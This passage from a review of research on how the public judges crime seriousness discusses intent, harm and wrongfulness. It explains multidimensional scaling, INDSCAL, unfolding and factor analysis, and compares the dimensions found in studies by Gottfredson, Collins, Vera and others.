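Differences in method don't explain everything, since the Dallas and Istanbul results differed on both kinds of analysis. Akdeniz suggests that culture may be responsible, but also that young, urban, educated people may think more about victims and social harm. We can't separate these explanations because one sample was made up of students and the other was a cross-section of a city.

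### Intent

Intent, which criminal law calls *mens rea* or "guilty mind", is the most obvious candidate for a third criterion. According to Akdeniz, Sebba (1980) found that people regard an offence as more serious when the offender meant to commit it. Fishman, Kraus and Cohen (1986) found that personal injury and criminal intent together accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in seriousness, and that the two were unrelated.

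Many later researchers nevertheless asked only about harm and wrongfulness. *Measuring the public's perceptions of crime seriousness* (2025), which reviews the field and develops a new scale, criticises this work for often failing to combine intent systematically with harm and wrongfulness. It also argues that researchers have paid too little attention to the broader category an offence belongs to.

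Kluin, Ansems and Brands (2025), in *On bad intentions and harmful consequences*, tested how intent and harm affect the perceived seriousness of environmental crime. They recruited Dutch adults through social media and had them read a scenario, varying only whether the offender acted intentionally and whether the crime caused considerable harm. After excluding people who dropped out or misunderstood the scenario, they had 261 participants. Both intent and harm made the crime seem more serious. Because the researchers varied these facts themselves, they can conclude that intent and harm caused the difference, whereas the rating studies show only that harm and wrongfulness correlate with seriousness.

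They also found that intent made less difference when the crime had done considerable harm, and harm made less difference when the offender had meant it. Warr's rule predicts this pattern, but simply adding the two factors doesn't. The pattern could also appear because people had little room left at the top of the rating scale. The participants were far from typical, since about half had a university education and 80 per cent of those who reported their vote had chosen a progressive party. That could easily have raised their ratings of all the scenarios, making such a ceiling more likely.

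Environmental crime also raises the question of whose harm counts. Adriaenssen and colleagues distinguished between harm to individuals, businesses, government and society, and Kluin and colleagues argue for adding animals, plants and ecosystems. In Istanbul, the question about harm mentioned only victims. Students who took it literally might have given tax evasion or a polluted river a low harm score and counted the damage to everyone else as part of the act's wrongfulness.

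Whether intent is a separate criterion depends on what wrongfulness includes. Warr linked wrongfulness to *mens rea*, and Kluin and colleagues treat intent as one part of wrongfulness. On this view, people think a deliberate offence is more serious because they think it is more wrong. Intent would be a third criterion only if it made an offence more serious without making it more wrong. To test this, a researcher would have to vary the offender's intent and ask for ratings of harm, wrongfulness and seriousness. Akdeniz wrote in 2020 that nobody had studied how intent affects ratings of harm and wrongfulness.

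### What people add to the description

Brief descriptions of crimes, such as "stealing an unlocked car", leave out intent, motive and most of the consequences. In *Seriousness of Crime*, Blum-West (1985) gave descriptions of ten crimes to 50 heads of households in a medium-sized city in the American South and held long, open-ended interviews with them. They imagined many details that the descriptions left out, including what the offender and victim were like and the circumstances of the crime, and they often pictured the worst case. They considered physical and economic harm, but also the offender's character, intent, motive and purpose.

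In the National Survey of Crime Severity, whose scores Warr reprints in his review, a factory knowingly polluting a city's water supply scored 39.1 if twenty people died, 19.9 if one person died and 6.9 if one person fell ill without needing treatment. When the description mentioned no consequences, the score was 13.0. People thus rated the crime with no stated consequences as nearly twice as serious as the one that made somebody slightly ill, presumably because they imagined something worse than a mild illness.

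People also fill in who the offender is. A man stabbing his wife to death scored 39.2 in the same survey, and a woman stabbing her husband to death scored 27.9. A fatal stabbing with no details about either person scored 35.7, closer to the score for the man. Akdeniz tested this directly by giving about half of the students versions of eight offences with less information about the offender. This made no reliable difference for seven of them. "A man running his hands over a woman on a bus" was rated as serious when the description left out the man, probably because the students imagined one anyway. The exception was "ten high school boys beating up a classmate", which averaged 6.91 for seriousness but only 4.58 without the number of attackers, presumably because students wouldn't guess that there were ten.

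When people rate the harm or wrongfulness of a briefly described crime, they are partly rating the version they imagine. Blum-West concluded that the public may agree about crimes that are clearly intentional and committed from evil motives, but disagree about the same crimes under other conditions.

### Do the questions create the criteria?

Any study that asks people to rate harm and wrongfulness may lead them to use these criteria when they judge seriousness. Someone answering a survey quickly may normally go by an overall impression of how bad a crime is. If they are first asked how harmful and how wrong it is, they may instead base their seriousness rating on those two answers. The questions could also increase agreement by giving everyone the same things to consider.

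The objection applies most strongly to Adriaenssen and colleagues, who told people to consider a crime's wrongfulness, the severity of its harm and how often it occurs when rating its seriousness. Their results can show how people weigh these factors when told to, but not whether people would have considered them unprompted.

One precaution is to ask about seriousness first, as Akdeniz did. It didn't work perfectly, because the students had just read the names of both criteria. Before they saw the list of crimes, they answered a question checking that they understood the task, and its possible answers included the moral wrongness of the crime and the harm it caused. Asking about seriousness first can also affect the later ratings. People who have already called a crime very serious may feel that they should call it very wrong and very harmful too, which would make both criteria seem better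 predictors than they are.

Harm and intent affect ratings even when researchers don't ask about either. The national survey asked only about seriousness, yet intentionally injuring someone who then died scored 35.6, nearly twice as much as killing someone by reckless driving. The victim died in both cases, so the number of deaths can't explain the difference. Harm mattered too, since an attempted shooting in which the gun misfired scored less than half as much as a fatal stabbing. Each respondent rated only a small share of the offences, so most wouldn't have seen both offences in either pair and worked out what the researchers had changed.

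Blum-West's interviews support the same reply, since people talked about harm and intent when the interviewer had given them only a short description of a crime. The focus groups in the Scottish Sentencing Council's *public attitudes to sentences for environmental and wildlife offences* may support it too. Participants wanted to know whether offenders had acted intentionally and how reckless or negligent they had been, and thought that both culpability and harm should affect the sentence. But they were discussing sentences, which may make people think of blame more readily than a question about seriousness does.

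This evidence makes it unlikely that researchers created the two criteria by asking about them. The objection is much stronger against the exact weights, because a survey that names harm and wrongfulness may well change how much attention people pay to each. The evidence also doesn't show whether people use other criteria that the questionnaires left out. Researchers can avoid naming any criteria by asking only how similar two crimes are, then inferring which differences people noticed.

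## How does multidimensional scaling find the dimensions behind judgements?

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) turns judgements of how alike items are into a map, with more similar items closer together. Researchers then look for directions on the map along which the items change recognisably, such as from accidental to deliberate. They treat these directions as the dimensions behind the judgements.

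Borg, Groenen and Mair (2018), in *Applied Multidimensional Scaling and Unfolding*, introduce the method by writing the names of seven crimes on cards. Their data are correlations between crime rates in the 50 US states. Murder rates correlate at .81 with assault rates but only at .06 with larceny rates, so the murder card belongs near the assault card and far from the larceny card. A person can make the map by laying the cards on a table in any arrangement, then repeatedly measuring the distances with a ruler, comparing them with the correlations and shifting the cards a little to improve the match. A computer program does this faster. The finished map shows which crimes are common in the same states, so researchers who want to know how people see crimes have to start from people's judgements instead.

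### Collecting the judgements

The most direct way is to have people rate the similarity of every possible pair of items. Forsyth and Pope (1984), in *Ethical Ideology and Judgments of Social Psychological Research*, did this with 15 psychology experiments, including Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which subjects believed they were giving someone dangerous electric shocks. Twenty-four students rated the "ethical similarity" of all 105 pairs on a scale from 1 to 9. These and some other ratings took them about four hours. Like paired comparison, the method is practical only for short lists.

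Card sorts are quicker. Each person puts the offences that seem alike into the same pile, and the researcher counts how many people put each pair together. If 40 out of 50 people put burglary with car theft, their dissimilarity could be 1 − 40/50, or 0.2. *More on Multidimensional Scaling and Unfolding in R* (Mair, Groenen and de Leeuw, 2022) gives a conversion that also corrects for some items being grouped with others more often in general. But a sort reveals little about any one person, since it records only whether they put two crimes in the same pile.

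Researchers can also derive dissimilarities from existing ratings, for example by calculating how far apart two crimes' seriousness ratings are across all respondents. Two crimes then count as alike if people rate them as equally serious, even if people see them as very different kinds of act, so the resulting map shows something different from one based on similarity ratings.

### Fitting the map

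Suppose people rate how different crimes are, giving 3 to an assault and a death by careless driving, 4 to the assault and a fraud, and 5 to the driving death and the fraud. A flat map can place the crimes at exactly these distances, with the assault at (4, 3), the driving death at (4, 0) and the fraud at (0, 3). The first coordinate might stand for violence, counting any physical injury, and the second for intent.

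A single line can't match them, because the two shorter distances would have to add up to the longest. One reasonable attempt puts the driving death at 0, the assault at 2.5 and the fraud at 6, which gives distances of 2.5, 3.5 and 6 instead of 3, 4 and 5. Stress measures how bad the mismatch is:

stress = √( Σ(d̂<sub>ij</sub> − d<sub>ij</sub>)² / Σd<sub>ij</sub>² )

Here *d*<sub>ij</sub> is the distance between items *i* and *j* on the map, *d̂*<sub>ij</sub> is the distance the judgements imply, and the sums run over all pairs. On the line, the squared errors add up to 1.5 and the squared distances to 54.5, so the stress is about 0.17. The best possible line has a stress of about 0.16, and the flat map has zero stress.

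This calculation treats people's similarity ratings as exact measurements, which is a strong assumption. Kruskal (1964), in *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis*, assumed only that the more dissimilar two items are, the farther apart they should be. He built on Roger Shepard's 1962 papers, which Meulman, in *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling*, credits with starting this approach. Kruskal's *d̂* stands for the numbers closest to the map's distances that still follow the order of the judgements.

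The line fits perfectly by that standard, because 2.5, 3.5 and 6 are in the same order as 3, 4 and 5. Three items are too few to rule out such a fit, so the stress is zero even though one of the two dimensions is missing. With 15 items, there are 105 dissimilarities to match and only 30 coordinates to adjust in two dimensions, so a map with a dimension missing is much more likely to fit badly.

Stress depends heavily on how strictly the distances on the map must match the dissimilarities. Mair and colleagues fitted the same data on eight intelligence-test items in several ways. The stress was .227 when the distances had to be proportional to the dissimilarities, and .015 when they only had to be in the same order. A low stress therefore means little unless the reader knows which requirement the analyst used.

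A program that fits the map by moving the points in small steps can also get stuck in an arrangement that no small step improves, even though a quite different arrangement would fit better. The usual remedy is to start again from many random arrangements and compare the results. In an example with 12 countries, Mair and colleagues got a stress of .2185 from the standard starting point and .2178 from the best of 100 random ones. When the differences are that small, they recommend choosing whichever map with acceptable stress is easiest to interpret. That is sensible for exploring the data, but it makes the map weaker evidence for the interpretation that guided the choice.

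### Choosing the number of dimensions

Adding a dimension gives the points more room, so it should never make the best fit worse. Analysts usually fit maps with two, three, four and more dimensions and look for the "elbow", the point after which stress falls only slightly. Forsyth and Pope tried two to five dimensions. They considered the drop in stress, the share of variation in the similarity ratings that each map explained, and whether they could make sense of the dimensions. They chose three dimensions for two of their four groups of students and four dimensions for the other two, with stress between .16 and .21.

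As a rule of thumb, Kruskal suggested treating a stress of .20 as poor, .10 as fair, .05 as good and .025 as excellent. By that standard, all four of Forsyth and Pope's maps would be poor or not much better. But Mair and colleagues warn against applying these labels mechanically, partly because stress rises with the number of items. A map of 50 crimes will normally have higher stress than a map of ten, even if people judged both sets equally carefully.

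A better check is to shuffle the dissimilarities among the pairs at random, fit a new map, and repeat this several hundred times. If the real data don't fit clearly better than the shuffled data, the map probably doesn't reflect any real structure. Mair and colleagues ran this test on nine ratings of managers' performance. Their two-dimensional map had a stress of .241, and about 29 per cent of the shuffled versions fitted at least as well. But most real data have some structure, so passing the test doesn't show that the analyst has chosen the right number of dimensions. Another useful check is to leave out one item at a time and see whether the other items keep roughly the same positions.

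### Naming the dimensions

An MDS program produces coordinates without labels. In ordinary MDS the axes are also arbitrary, because rotating the map changes none of the distances. Violence and intent might therefore run diagonally across the map rather than along its two axes.

To name a direction, researchers ask people to rate each item separately on properties such as violence or intent, and then test whether these ratings rise steadily across the map. With two dimensions, they find the values of *a*, *b*₁ and *b*₂ that make

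rating = *a* + *b*₁x₁ + *b*₂x₂

fit best, where x₁ and x₂ are an item's coordinates. The two slopes give the direction in which the property increases, and the fit shows how well the map captures it. Mair and colleagues give an example with 60 mental states, mapped according to how much brain scans of them differed. The map accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in how emotional people considered each state, but for less than 9 per cent of the variation in a rating labelled "mind". "Emotion" is therefore a passable name for a direction on this map, and "mind" is not.

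Forsyth and Pope used the simpler method of correlating each dimension with such ratings. Their students had rated every experiment on nine properties, including deception, invasion of privacy and possible physical harm. For the students they call situationists, who want good outcomes but distrust universal moral rules, one dimension correlated at −.93 with deception, −.75 with the chance of upsetting the subjects and .58 with informed consent. Forsyth and Pope interpreted this dimension as a balance of costs and benefits. One could just as well call it honesty, since deception had the strongest correlation.

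Forsyth and Pope also tested 14 dimensions against nine properties, giving 126 correlations, each based on only 15 experiments. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about six would look significant by chance. They also had 18 other people rate the experiments, and report that these ratings generally supported the labels.

This method reintroduces the researcher's own list of criteria, which similarity ratings were supposed to avoid. The list can't influence the similarity judgements as long as people make those first, as Forsyth and Pope's students did, but it can still limit what the researcher finds. If people distinguish crimes by how cowardly they are and the researcher hasn't asked for ratings of cowardice, the researcher will name that dimension after whichever rated criterion correlates with it, or leave it unnamed.

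### Allowing for differences between people

Researchers used to average dissimilarities over everyone before fitting a map, according to slides by Heiser (2016). They assumed that people used the same dimensions and differed only randomly. Carroll and Chang (1970) changed this practice with *Analysis of Individual Differences in Multidimensional Scaling*. Their method, which became known as INDSCAL, kept the common dimensions but let each person weight them differently. According to Heiser's written commentary for the Psychometric Society, C. B. Horan had submitted the same model to a journal in 1964, but he died in a road accident and it was not published until 1969.

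In INDSCAL, the distance between items *x* and *y* for a given person is

d = √( Σ w<sub>t</sub>(x<sub>t</sub> − y<sub>t</sub>)² )

where the sum runs over the dimensions *t*, and *w*<sub>t</sub> is the person's weight on dimension *t*. A weight of zero means that the person ignores the dimension.

A person's weights affect how far apart two offences are for that person. Suppose Anna has a weight of 1 on violence and 0.25 on intent, and Ben has 0.25 on violence and 1 on intent. The assault and the driving death differ only in intent, by 3, so they are √(0.25 × 3²) = 1.5 apart for Anna and √(1 × 3²) = 3 apart for Ben.

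| Pair of offences | Equal weights of 1 | Anna (1 on violence, 0.25 on intent) | Ben (0.25 on violence, 1 on intent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault and driving death | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Assault and fraud | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Driving death and fraud | 5 | 4.3 | 3.6 |

Anna sees the assault as most like the driving death, because both leave someone injured or dead, while Ben sees it as most like the fraud, because both were intentional. If a researcher averaged their answers, the assault would be 2.25 from the driving death and 3 from the fraud, which would hide Ben's view that the assault is most like the fraud.

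The weights also determine the direction of the axes. Halving a map's height changes its distances differently from squeezing it along a diagonal, so only certain axes will fit everyone's judgements at once. Analysts can then interpret the axes directly instead of searching the map for meaningful directions. But if everyone had the same weights, the axes would be as arbitrary as before.

INDSCAL can fail when its assumption of common dimensions is wrong. Forsyth and Pope first tried a model of this kind on all their students. The stress stayed high however many dimensions they used, and the estimates kept changing as the program ran. They concluded that the four groups used different dimensions and fitted a separate map for each. They may be right, but each group had only five to seven members, and too little data could also explain the unstable estimates. Carroll and Chang had criticised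 an earlier method that mapped different kinds of people separately, because they thought it would be very surprising if the maps had nothing in common.

Separate maps are also hard to compare. Forsyth and Pope correlated the dimensions of one group's map with those of another's, and some matched closely, with correlations of up to .80. But if the axes of each map were free to rotate, the dimensions of two identical maps could correlate weakly because one map had been rotated. To compare the maps fairly, an analyst would first have to rotate one to match the other as closely as possible.

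### Unfolding

Unfolding starts from ordinary ratings, so nobody has to compare pairs. It places the raters on the same map as the items and chooses the positions so that each rater's distance from an item matches the rating. For seriousness, a large distance means that the rater regards the offence as very grave. In *p* dimensions, the distance between rater *i* and offence *j* is

d<sub>ij</sub> = √( Σ(x<sub>is</sub> − y<sub>js</sub>)² )

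where the sum runs over the dimensions *s*, *x* gives the rater's position and *y* the offence's.

On the map of three offences, a rater at (0, 0) would give the assault 5, the driving death 4 and the fraud 3. A rater at (1, −1) would also give the assault 5, but the driving death 3.2 and the fraud 4.1. The two raters share the same map but disagree about whether the driving death or the fraud is worse because they have different positions on it. INDSCAL instead describes how people tell offences apart, without giving them positions on the map. That may have nothing to do with how much they condemn the offences.

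The simplest form of unfolding assumes that a rating of 7 means the same thing from everyone. Mair and colleagues describe a version without this assumption, which estimates a separate relation between ratings and distances for each person. This version suits crime ratings better when some people give high scores to everything, but it has to estimate far more quantities from the same answers.

Ratings that barely vary cause a more serious problem. If nearly everyone gives every crime 9 out of 10, a program can put all the raters at one point and all the crimes on a circle around them. Every distance between a rater and a crime is then the same, and the stress is close to zero, but the map doesn't show how the crimes differ. Analysts call this a degenerate solution. It is a risk in research on crime seriousness because many ratings lie near the top of the scale.

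One remedy is to penalise maps on which the distances are too equal. Mair and colleagues describe a method that multiplies a measure based on stress by 1 + ω/ν², where ν is the standard deviation of the required distances divided by their mean, and ω is usually 1. With ω at 1, the factor rises from 5 when ν is 0.5 to 101 when ν is 0.1. This steers the program away from the circle, but it can't recover differences that the raters never expressed.

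### How factor analysis differs

Factor analysis also starts from ratings, but it looks at how they correlate across people. If those who rate cannabis use as more serious than most people do also take an unusually severe view of prostitution, the two ratings correlate, and the analysis may attribute this to a common factor. It treats person *i*'s rating of crime *j* as

r<sub>ij</sub> = m<sub>j</sub> + Σ l<sub>js</sub>f<sub>is</sub> + e<sub>ij</sub>

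where *m*<sub>j</sub> is the crime's average rating, *f*<sub>is</sub> is the person's score on factor *s*, *l*<sub>js</sub> is how strongly that factor affects ratings of the crime, and *e*<sub>ij</sub> is what remains.

Calculating correlations removes each crime's average rating, so factor analysis explains why people differ about a crime, not why they rank murder above theft. If everyone added three points to their rating for murder, the factors would stay the same. A factor may also reflect how people use the scale. When some people give high scores to everything and others give low scores, ratings of all the crimes correlate, and a single strong factor can appear even if the crimes have little in common.

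Factor analysis and unfolding overlap. Mair and colleagues describe a variant of unfolding that amounts to principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. It represents each rater by an arrow rather than a point, and ratings rise as items lie farther in the arrow's direction. This may suit seriousness better than distance from a point does, since more harm should normally make a crime worse in any rater's judgement.

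### From similarity to seriousness

People may sort offences by a dimension that doesn't affect how bad they think the offences are. For example, they might well put car theft and causing death by careless driving in the same pile because both involve cars, without thinking that involving a car makes a crime any worse.

Forsyth and Pope, for example, needed four dimensions to account for situationists' similarity ratings, but only two had much to do with how unethical these students thought the experiments were. One correlated with the ratings of unethicality at −.84 and the other at .49, just short of the paper's threshold for significance. The remaining two correlated at −.03 and −.07. The students were comparing the experiments' ethics, so researchers who ask only how similar two crimes are should expect at least as large a gap between the dimensions they find and judgements of seriousness.

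The same caution applies to the weights in INDSCAL. Ben's high weight on intent means that intent affects which offences he considers alike, but he might still rate their seriousness purely by the injuries. To find out, a researcher would also need his seriousness ratings, to test how far they depend on each dimension.

A map can also miss an important property, because a dimension appears only if the items differ on it. If every offence on the list is deliberate, intent won't appear on the map, however much it affects people's judgements of seriousness. Researchers therefore influence which dimensions appear by choosing the items. Forsyth and Pope picked 13 of their 15 experiments mainly because the procedures were controversial, so harm and deception were likely to feature prominently.

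Even when a dimension predicts seriousness, people may be responding to something else. Forsyth and Pope acknowledge that multidimensional scaling is a correlational method and that only experiments varying each dimension could show what causes the judgements. Kluin and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on environmental crime.

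## Which dimensions do people use to tell crimes apart?

Researchers have reported between two and six dimensions behind people's judgements of crime. Physical harm and intent appear most often. The others depend a good deal on which offences the researchers chose and what they asked about them. Several of these are types of offence, such as fraud, rather than properties that every offence has to some degree.

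A property can explain how people rank crimes in general only if crimes of different types can have more or less of it. Burglary and assault can both be more or less harmful and more or less deliberate, so harm and intent could explain why someone ranks one above the other. Being a fraud isn't a matter of degree in this way. If people group all frauds together, they evidently see a resemblance, but that doesn't explain why they think one fraud is worse than another or how they rank fraud against burglary.

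### Violence, injury and intent

Sherman and Dowdle applied multidimensional scaling to perceptions of crime and punishment in 1974. Forgas (1980), in *Images Of Crime*, used it to study how people picture crimes and found four dimensions: concern, violence, commonness and intentionality. Violence and intentionality describe what the offender did. Commonness is about how often such crimes happen, and people may well notice that a crime is rare without thinking that makes it worse. Concern sounds more like an overall judgment of a crime than a reason for that judgment.

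A crime's objective seriousness was only loosely related to its place on the map. People's own views of seriousness may still have been related to the four dimensions, since objective seriousness is an outside measure. Forgas also found that people's sex, political orientation and personality were related to how they saw crime.

The map also separated offences against people, property and public order. A type of crime can therefore correspond to an area of the map, where offences are similar on several dimensions at once. Robberies, for example, might all be fairly violent and clearly intentional.

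Fishman, Kraus and Cohen (1986), in *Multidimensional Approach to the Problem of Crime Seriousness*, concluded that two criteria underlie severity: criminal intent and degree of injury. They asked randomly selected people to sort index cards describing specific crimes into groups of similar crimes, then rank the crimes within each group by severity. They analyzed the results using smallest space analysis, a form of multidimensional scaling that relies only on the order of the similarities.

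These correspond roughly to two of Forgas's dimensions, although a careless driver can injure someone without being violent, and a robber can threaten violence without injuring anyone. People can sort cards by similarity without being given a list of criteria, so the study is fairly good evidence that they notice intent and injury without a prompt. The severity rankings are more limited, because someone who put the assaults in one group and the frauds in another never had to say whether the worst fraud was worse than the mildest assault.

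### Gottfredson's six components

*Exploring the Dimensions of Judged Offense Seriousness* (Gottfredson, 1981) is the largest of these studies. Gottfredson wanted to include many minor offences, which earlier researchers had neglected. He randomly chose two police reports for each type of misdemeanour in the 1977 caseload of a New York State probation department, and broke them down into separate acts. Adding items from earlier surveys gave him about 2,500 statements, which he cut to 162, ranging from impulsively killing a stranger to loitering. He had 1,024 students at five colleges rate each one from 1 to 15.

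Gottfredson thought multidimensional scaling would be too difficult with such complex items. Comparing every pair would also have meant 13,041 comparisons. He used principal component analysis instead, first to see how far the students agreed. In place of the usual correlation between offences *j* and *k*, he calculated

C<sub>jk</sub> = Σ(x<sub>ij</sub> − m)(x<sub>ik</sub> − m) / √( Σ(x<sub>ij</sub> − m)² Σ(x<sub>ik</sub> − m)² )

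where *x*<sub>ij</sub> is student *i*'s rating of offence *j*, *m* is the average of all the ratings of all the offences, and the sums run over the students. An ordinary correlation would subtract each offence's own average. Suppose that *m* is 8 and that students give both murder and rape either 14 or 15, apparently at random. The ordinary correlation between the two crimes is zero, but *C* is about .99, because everyone agrees that both are grave.

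One component accounted for 31 per cent of the variation and closely followed the offences' average seriousness. Another accounted for 21 per cent and consisted mainly of offences in the middle of the scale. Gottfredson counted both as agreement, about half of the variation in total, but the second component looks more like disagreement. Offences in the middle have averages close to *m*, so subtracting *m* from their ratings leaves mostly differences between students. The second component therefore probably separates students who rated everything high from those who rated everything low.

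He then analysed ordinary correlations, which reflect only the differences between people. This produced six components, which together accounted for 44 per cent of the variation:

- **Vice** included prostitution, gambling, adultery and using marijuana.
- **Bodily harm** included stabbings, rapes and most killings.
- **Property loss** covered theft, burglary, vandalism and robbery.
- **Tertiary victimization** covered offences by people in power or against whole groups, such as racial discrimination in hiring, false arrest and polluting a water supply.
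- **Fraud** included passing counterfeit money and using someone else's driving licence.
- **Serious drug offences** were mainly making, smuggling and selling drugs.

Gottfredson split the students randomly in half, analysed each half separately, and found the same six components in both. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, four components scored above .95, fraud scored .89, and serious drug offences scored .87. The components are unlikely to be flukes of the sample. But both halves rated the same offences, so a different list of offences might produce different components.

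The list of offences affected how important each component looked. Property loss and vice each accounted for over a tenth of the variation, while fraud and serious drug offences each accounted for less than a twentieth. But Gottfredson's later scales used 38 offences for property loss and 32 for vice, compared with eight for fraud and six for drugs. He acknowledged that the fraud and drug components might be small simply because he had included so few of these offences.

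Students also differed more in how severely they rated crimes overall than in how they rated particular types of crime. Before Gottfredson rotated the components to make them easier to interpret, the largest accounted for 27 per cent of the variation and the next for only 6 per cent. The largest component probably reflects some students rating nearly everything higher than others did, whether because they took crime more seriously or because they preferred large numbers. Rotation spread this difference over all six components.

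Some offences were grouped oddly. Pushing or shoving someone belonged with property loss and was almost unrelated to bodily harm. A juvenile repeatedly running away from home came under tertiary victimization. Gottfredson suggested that students were really judging the parents. That is possible, but an explanation thought up afterwards could make almost any offence fit.

### Equally serious for different reasons?

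Gottfredson compared seriousness to the "bigness" of sticks, adapting an example from the psychologist Warren Torgerson. People should agree closely when they judge the length of sticks, but when they judge bigness, they may struggle to compare a short, heavy stick with a long, light one. Some will go more by length and others by weight. Gottfredson thought people had the same difficulty comparing a theft with an assault.

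The analogy suits harm and intent better than it suits his own components. Every stick has both a length and a weight, but most crimes belong to only one of the six types, so his components are closer to categories than to dimensions.

Ratings for the six types overlapped a great deal, so he ruled out the possibility that the types were just successive stretches of a single scale, with vice at the bottom and violence at the top. Average ratings ran from −2.04 to 2.59, yet four offences from four different types scored almost the same: selling heroin (1.00), hitting someone with a blunt instrument (1.00), refusing to hire someone because of race (1.03) and robbing someone with a weapon (1.08).

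Gottfredson's components show that students who were unusually severe about one drug crime tended to be severe about others. He concluded that people may judge two offences equally serious "for different reasons". That may be true, but his analysis doesn't establish it, because the students could have judged drug crimes and assaults on the same grounds, such as harm, while disagreeing about how much harm drugs do.

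The same uncertainty affects his comparison with Sellin and Wolfgang's scale from the 1960s. The two sets of scores for 29 shared offences correlated at only .57, but at .83 when he left out a truancy item with different wording and three marijuana offences, which students now considered much less serious. Opinion about marijuana had evidently changed more than opinion about most other crimes. People might have changed their standards for judging vice, or kept them and decided that marijuana was less harmful than they had thought.

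In a second study, Gottfredson compared 112 of the students with 74 state troopers, 120 prison guards, 87 parole and probation officers, 64 judges and lawyers, and 74 prison inmates. Every group except the students came entirely or mainly from Maryland. The table gives four groups' average scores per offence, calculated from the totals he reported. Zero is an arbitrary point near the middle of the scale.

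| Component | Students | State troopers | Judges and lawyers | Inmates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vice | −0.43 | −0.56 | −1.30 | −0.78 |
| Bodily harm | 1.26 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Property loss | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.24 | −0.38 |
| Tertiary victimization | 0.58 | −0.07 | −0.27 | 0.11 |
| Fraud | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.48 | −0.41 |
| Serious drug offences | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

In Gottfredson's summary, people involved with the criminal justice system take every sort of crime less seriously than outsiders do. This is mostly right for these groups, but the troopers rated serious drug offences higher than the students did. General leniency can't explain why inmates were much more lenient than troopers about drugs and property crime but slightly harsher about tertiary victimization. It also can't explain why judges and lawyers were more lenient than inmates about vice but harsher about violence.

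An analysis using all six scores assigned 58 per cent of the students, 59.5 per cent of the inmates and half of the judges and lawyers to the correct group, compared with about 17 per cent expected by chance. It often misclassified troopers, guards and probation officers as one another. These success rates may be somewhat too high, because Gottfredson tested the formula on the same people he used to derive it. But they support treating the six types separately when comparing groups, though the types don't explain what made any one crime serious.

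### Thirteen crimes in Australia

In *Australian Attitudes to Crime*, Collins analysed a 1986 survey in which 2,550 people aged 14 and over scored 13 offences, with a bicycle theft set at 10. Collins mapped the offences using the correlations between their scores. A one-dimensional map had a stress (a measure of poor fit) of .15 when he used the logarithms of the scores and .19 when he used their ranks. With two dimensions, the stress fell to .06 and .07. A map based on the raw scores looked quite different because a few people had given some crimes scores in the thousands.

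Collins looked for groups of crimes instead of naming the axes. Shoplifting and homosexuality lay far from each other and from everything else. When he left them out, seven crimes formed a tight cluster: a fatal stabbing, heroin trafficking, fatal pollution, an industrial accident, armed robbery, wife beating and child beating. Burglary and three kinds of fraud were more scattered. The armed robbery was described as injuring nobody, and the description of heroin trafficking didn't mention injuries, so Collins concluded that people respond to potential as well as actual physical harm.

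The seven crimes in the cluster also have the seven highest average scores, from 289 for child beating to 948 for the stabbing. A simpler explanation may be that people who like large numbers give very high scores to all the grave crimes, which would make these scores correlate even if the crimes had nothing else in common. This can't be the whole explanation, because shoplifting and homosexuality had the two lowest averages and were still far apart.

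Two crimes with almost the same score provide better evidence that seriousness scores miss something that affects how people want crimes punished. Burglary averaged 98 and tax evasion 96, but 60 per cent of respondents would have sent the burglar to prison, compared with 13 per cent for the tax evader. Collins suggested that people felt more threatened by burglars.

### Animal abuse and illegal dumping

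The offences in these studies ranged from trivial to very serious, but Vera, Martín and colleagues (2025), in *Pets, protected animals and farm animals*, used much narrower sets. They wrote 40 scenarios based on press reports, ten on each of four topics: illegal dumping, abuse of pets, abuse of protected animals and abuse of farm animals. After exclusions they had 528 participants, nearly all from the Canary Islands. Each person rated the ten scenarios in one set for severity, lack of justification, indignation, intentionality and deserved punishment. They also rated how likely they would be to intervene personally or call the police.

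To measure how different two scenarios were on one of these scales, the researchers squared the difference between each person's two ratings and averaged the results. They then fitted a model like INDSCAL, but with weights for each of the seven rating scales instead of for each person.

Each of the four sets produced three dimensions. For dumping, the researchers called them reprobation, reaction and justification. Reprobation ranged from neighbours leaving old equipment on common land to a council letting badly treated sewage into the sea. It depended mostly on the ratings for punishment, indignation and severity. Reaction separated dumping that people would deal with themselves, such as bags of rubbish on a beach, from dumping they would report to the police, such as an abandoned car.

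Intentionality was a dimension for all three kinds of animal abuse but not for dumping, probably because participants saw all the dumping as about equally deliberate. Average intentionality ratings ranged only from 8.67 to 9.06 out of 10 for the dumping scenarios, compared with 5.86 to 8.75 for the farm animal scenarios.

The researchers calculated every distance from the seven ratings, so the dimensions could hardly be anything but combinations of those ratings. None of the ratings measured harm as such, for example, so harm could not appear under its own name. Some of the dimensions' names are also debatable. Intentionality supposedly helped define the justification dimension for dumping, with a weight of .375, but its weight on the reaction dimension was slightly higher, at .386.

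The distances themselves also combine two different things. For any pair of scenarios,

average squared difference = (difference between the two averages)² + variance of people's individual differences

The average severity ratings for dumping differed by at most 1.33 between any two scenarios, which adds 1.77 to the squared distance. For the pair with that difference, individual variation adds more than this unless the two ratings correlate above about .87. Two scenarios can therefore be far apart even if people find them equally severe on average, because individuals disagree about which is worse. The maps probably reflect such disagreements at least as much as differences between the averages.

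### What recurs, and what is only a type

The table sorts the results by whether they describe properties of the act, responses to it (what people feel or would do), or types (groups of similar offences).

| Study | Properties of the act | People's responses | Types of offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgas | Violence, commonness, intentionality | Concern | |
| Fishman and colleagues | Intent, degree of injury | | |
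| Gottfredson | | | Vice, bodily harm, property loss, tertiary victimization, fraud, serious drug offences |
| Collins | | | Physically harmful or dangerous crimes |
| Vera and colleagues: dumping | Justification | Reprobation, reaction | |
| Vera and colleagues: protected animals | Intentionality | Reprobation, reaction | |
| Vera and colleagues: pets | Intentionality, justification | Reprobation | |
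| Vera and colleagues: farm animals | Intentionality | Reaction, reprobation | |

Physical harm appears in some form in all four studies of crime in general, though Gottfredson's bodily harm component is a borderline case. It looks more like a group of grave violent crimes than a scale of how much an offence hurts someone, because a shove is grouped with the thefts when it should be at the mild end of such a scale.

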